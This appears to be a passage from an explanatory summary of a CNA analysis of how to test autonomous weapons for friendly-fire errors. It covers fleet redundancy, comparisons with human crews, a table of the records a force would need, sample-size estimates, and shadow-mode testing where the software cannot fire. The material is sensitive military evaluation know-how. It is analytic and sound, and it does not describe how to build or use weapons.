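Using two programs could also make a fleet-wide failure less likely. If half the jets used Hivemind and half used Lattice, a fault in one would affect only half the fleet. The force would have to test both programs, however. They could also still fail together if both relied on the same faulty sensor or were trained on similar examples.

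### Comparing autonomous weapons with people

CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong target. The study of drones in Afghanistan shows that analysts can make such comparisons, but also that the results are hard to interpret. CNA warns that the study's result was specific to that period and context.

The measured risk can depend on which accidents are counted. CNA cites an early study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, but were never at fault. A force that counted only accidents caused by a breach of the rules could conclude that its weapon was perfect. It should count every friendly aircraft, vehicle or person hit, regardless of fault.

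For a fair comparison, a force would need at least the following records for both autonomous and human-operated weapons:

| Record | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours armed near friendly forces, by mode and software version | How long the weapon could have done harm | A quiet night counts as much as a busy day |
| Number of friendly objects tracked | How many chances it had to make a mistake | It omits any that the sensor missed |
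| Near misses | Mistakes that a safeguard or luck stopped | Crews who fear punishment may not report them |
| Overrides | How often a person rejected the software's choice | The person may have been wrong |
| Attacks missed or engaged late | Whether the weapon avoids friendly fire by rarely firing | Real attacks may be too few to count |

Automatic recorders would help, because crews cannot report a mistake they did not notice. The comparison should also be between automatic and human-operated weapons that have done similar work. An automatic gun in an empty desert will probably have a better record than a human crew beside a busy runway, even if its software is worse at the job than the crew.

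Some comparisons with human-operated guns would be practical. Suppose human-operated guns at similar bases hit a friendly object once in 100,000 armed hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automatic gun is no worse, a force would need about 300,000 armed hours without such a hit. A hundred guns armed day and night could reach that total in 125 days. But the guns would be operating among friendly forces, and a fault might be discovered only when a gun hit someone.

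A safer test would have human crews run the defences as usual while the software, unable to fire, recorded what it would have shot at. A base with 200 friendly flights a day would take 150 days to collect the 30,000 error-free trials needed to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take about 41 years at one base, or 150 days at 100 similar bases. The flights would have to be varied enough to count as separate trials, and any change to the software would restart the count.

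This method measures only the software's choice of targets, because the firing circuit stays disconnected. It would not reveal a loose cable or a technician who forgot to unload the gun. The base would also need to fly its own drones as mock attackers, because software that never identifies anything as hostile would pass a test that used only friendly aircraft.
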